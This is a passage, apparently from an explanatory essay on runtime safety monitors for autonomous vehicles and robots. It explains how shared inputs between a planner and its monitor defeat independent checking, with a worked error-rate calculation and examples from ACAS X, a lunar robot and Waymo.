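| Specification | A gap of 0.2 metres is enough beside a parked van |

In each case, the monitor can work as designed and still approve the dangerous action. The proofs about the consequence engine had the same gap, because they took its predictions as given.

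Suppose a planner accepts a dangerous action once in 10,000 decisions, and a monitor misses one danger in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets past both once in a million decisions. Now suppose that half of the planner's errors come from an object list that the monitor also uses, and that the monitor misses all of these. With $p$ for the planner's error rate, $m$ for the monitor's miss rate and $c$ for the shared portion, the combined rate is

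$$p\,[\,c + (1-c)\,m\,] = 0.0001 \times [\,0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.01\,] \approx 0.00005$$

or about once in 20,000 decisions. Making the monitor perfect at everything else would hardly improve this. Giving it the object list from before the filter would.

A runtime check therefore helps when it is independent of the part that is wrong. Jeannin and colleagues suggested using their safe regions as a runtime check on ACAS X. The regions come from the physics of flight instead of the optimised table, so the check could catch the bad "do not climb" advice. But if the system had the wrong altitude for the intruder, both the table and the check would use it. The lunar robot's check doesn't use the planner's output or the inventory, but it relies on engineers to list the right preconditions. If they forgot to list "the destination is empty" for a handover, the robot would never verify it.

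A monitor also needs a sensible way to treat missing information. RAPPIDS counts unseen space as occupied, and the lunar rule blocks an irreversible action until a measurement resolves the uncertainty. In the delivery robot, by contrast, when the filter deletes a cyclist, the collision check treats the space as empty road. A monitor could catch this if the object list recorded which areas the software had checked.

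Such caution leads to more rejections, some of them wrong. Čaušević describes a method for preventing false rejections and a proof that it works in an abstract model. The robot also needs a safe action to take after a rejection, since stopping suddenly can cause a rear-end collision, as happened with Zoox's test vehicles.

Waymo's school-bus fault shows that a runtime monitor's protection depends on its inputs. A monitor with the rule "stay stopped while the bus's signals are active" could have kept the cars from driving on in autumn 2025, because the rule does not use the predictions that had changed. But if the monitor had used the remote worker's wrong answer about the signals, it would not have stopped the car in Austin.
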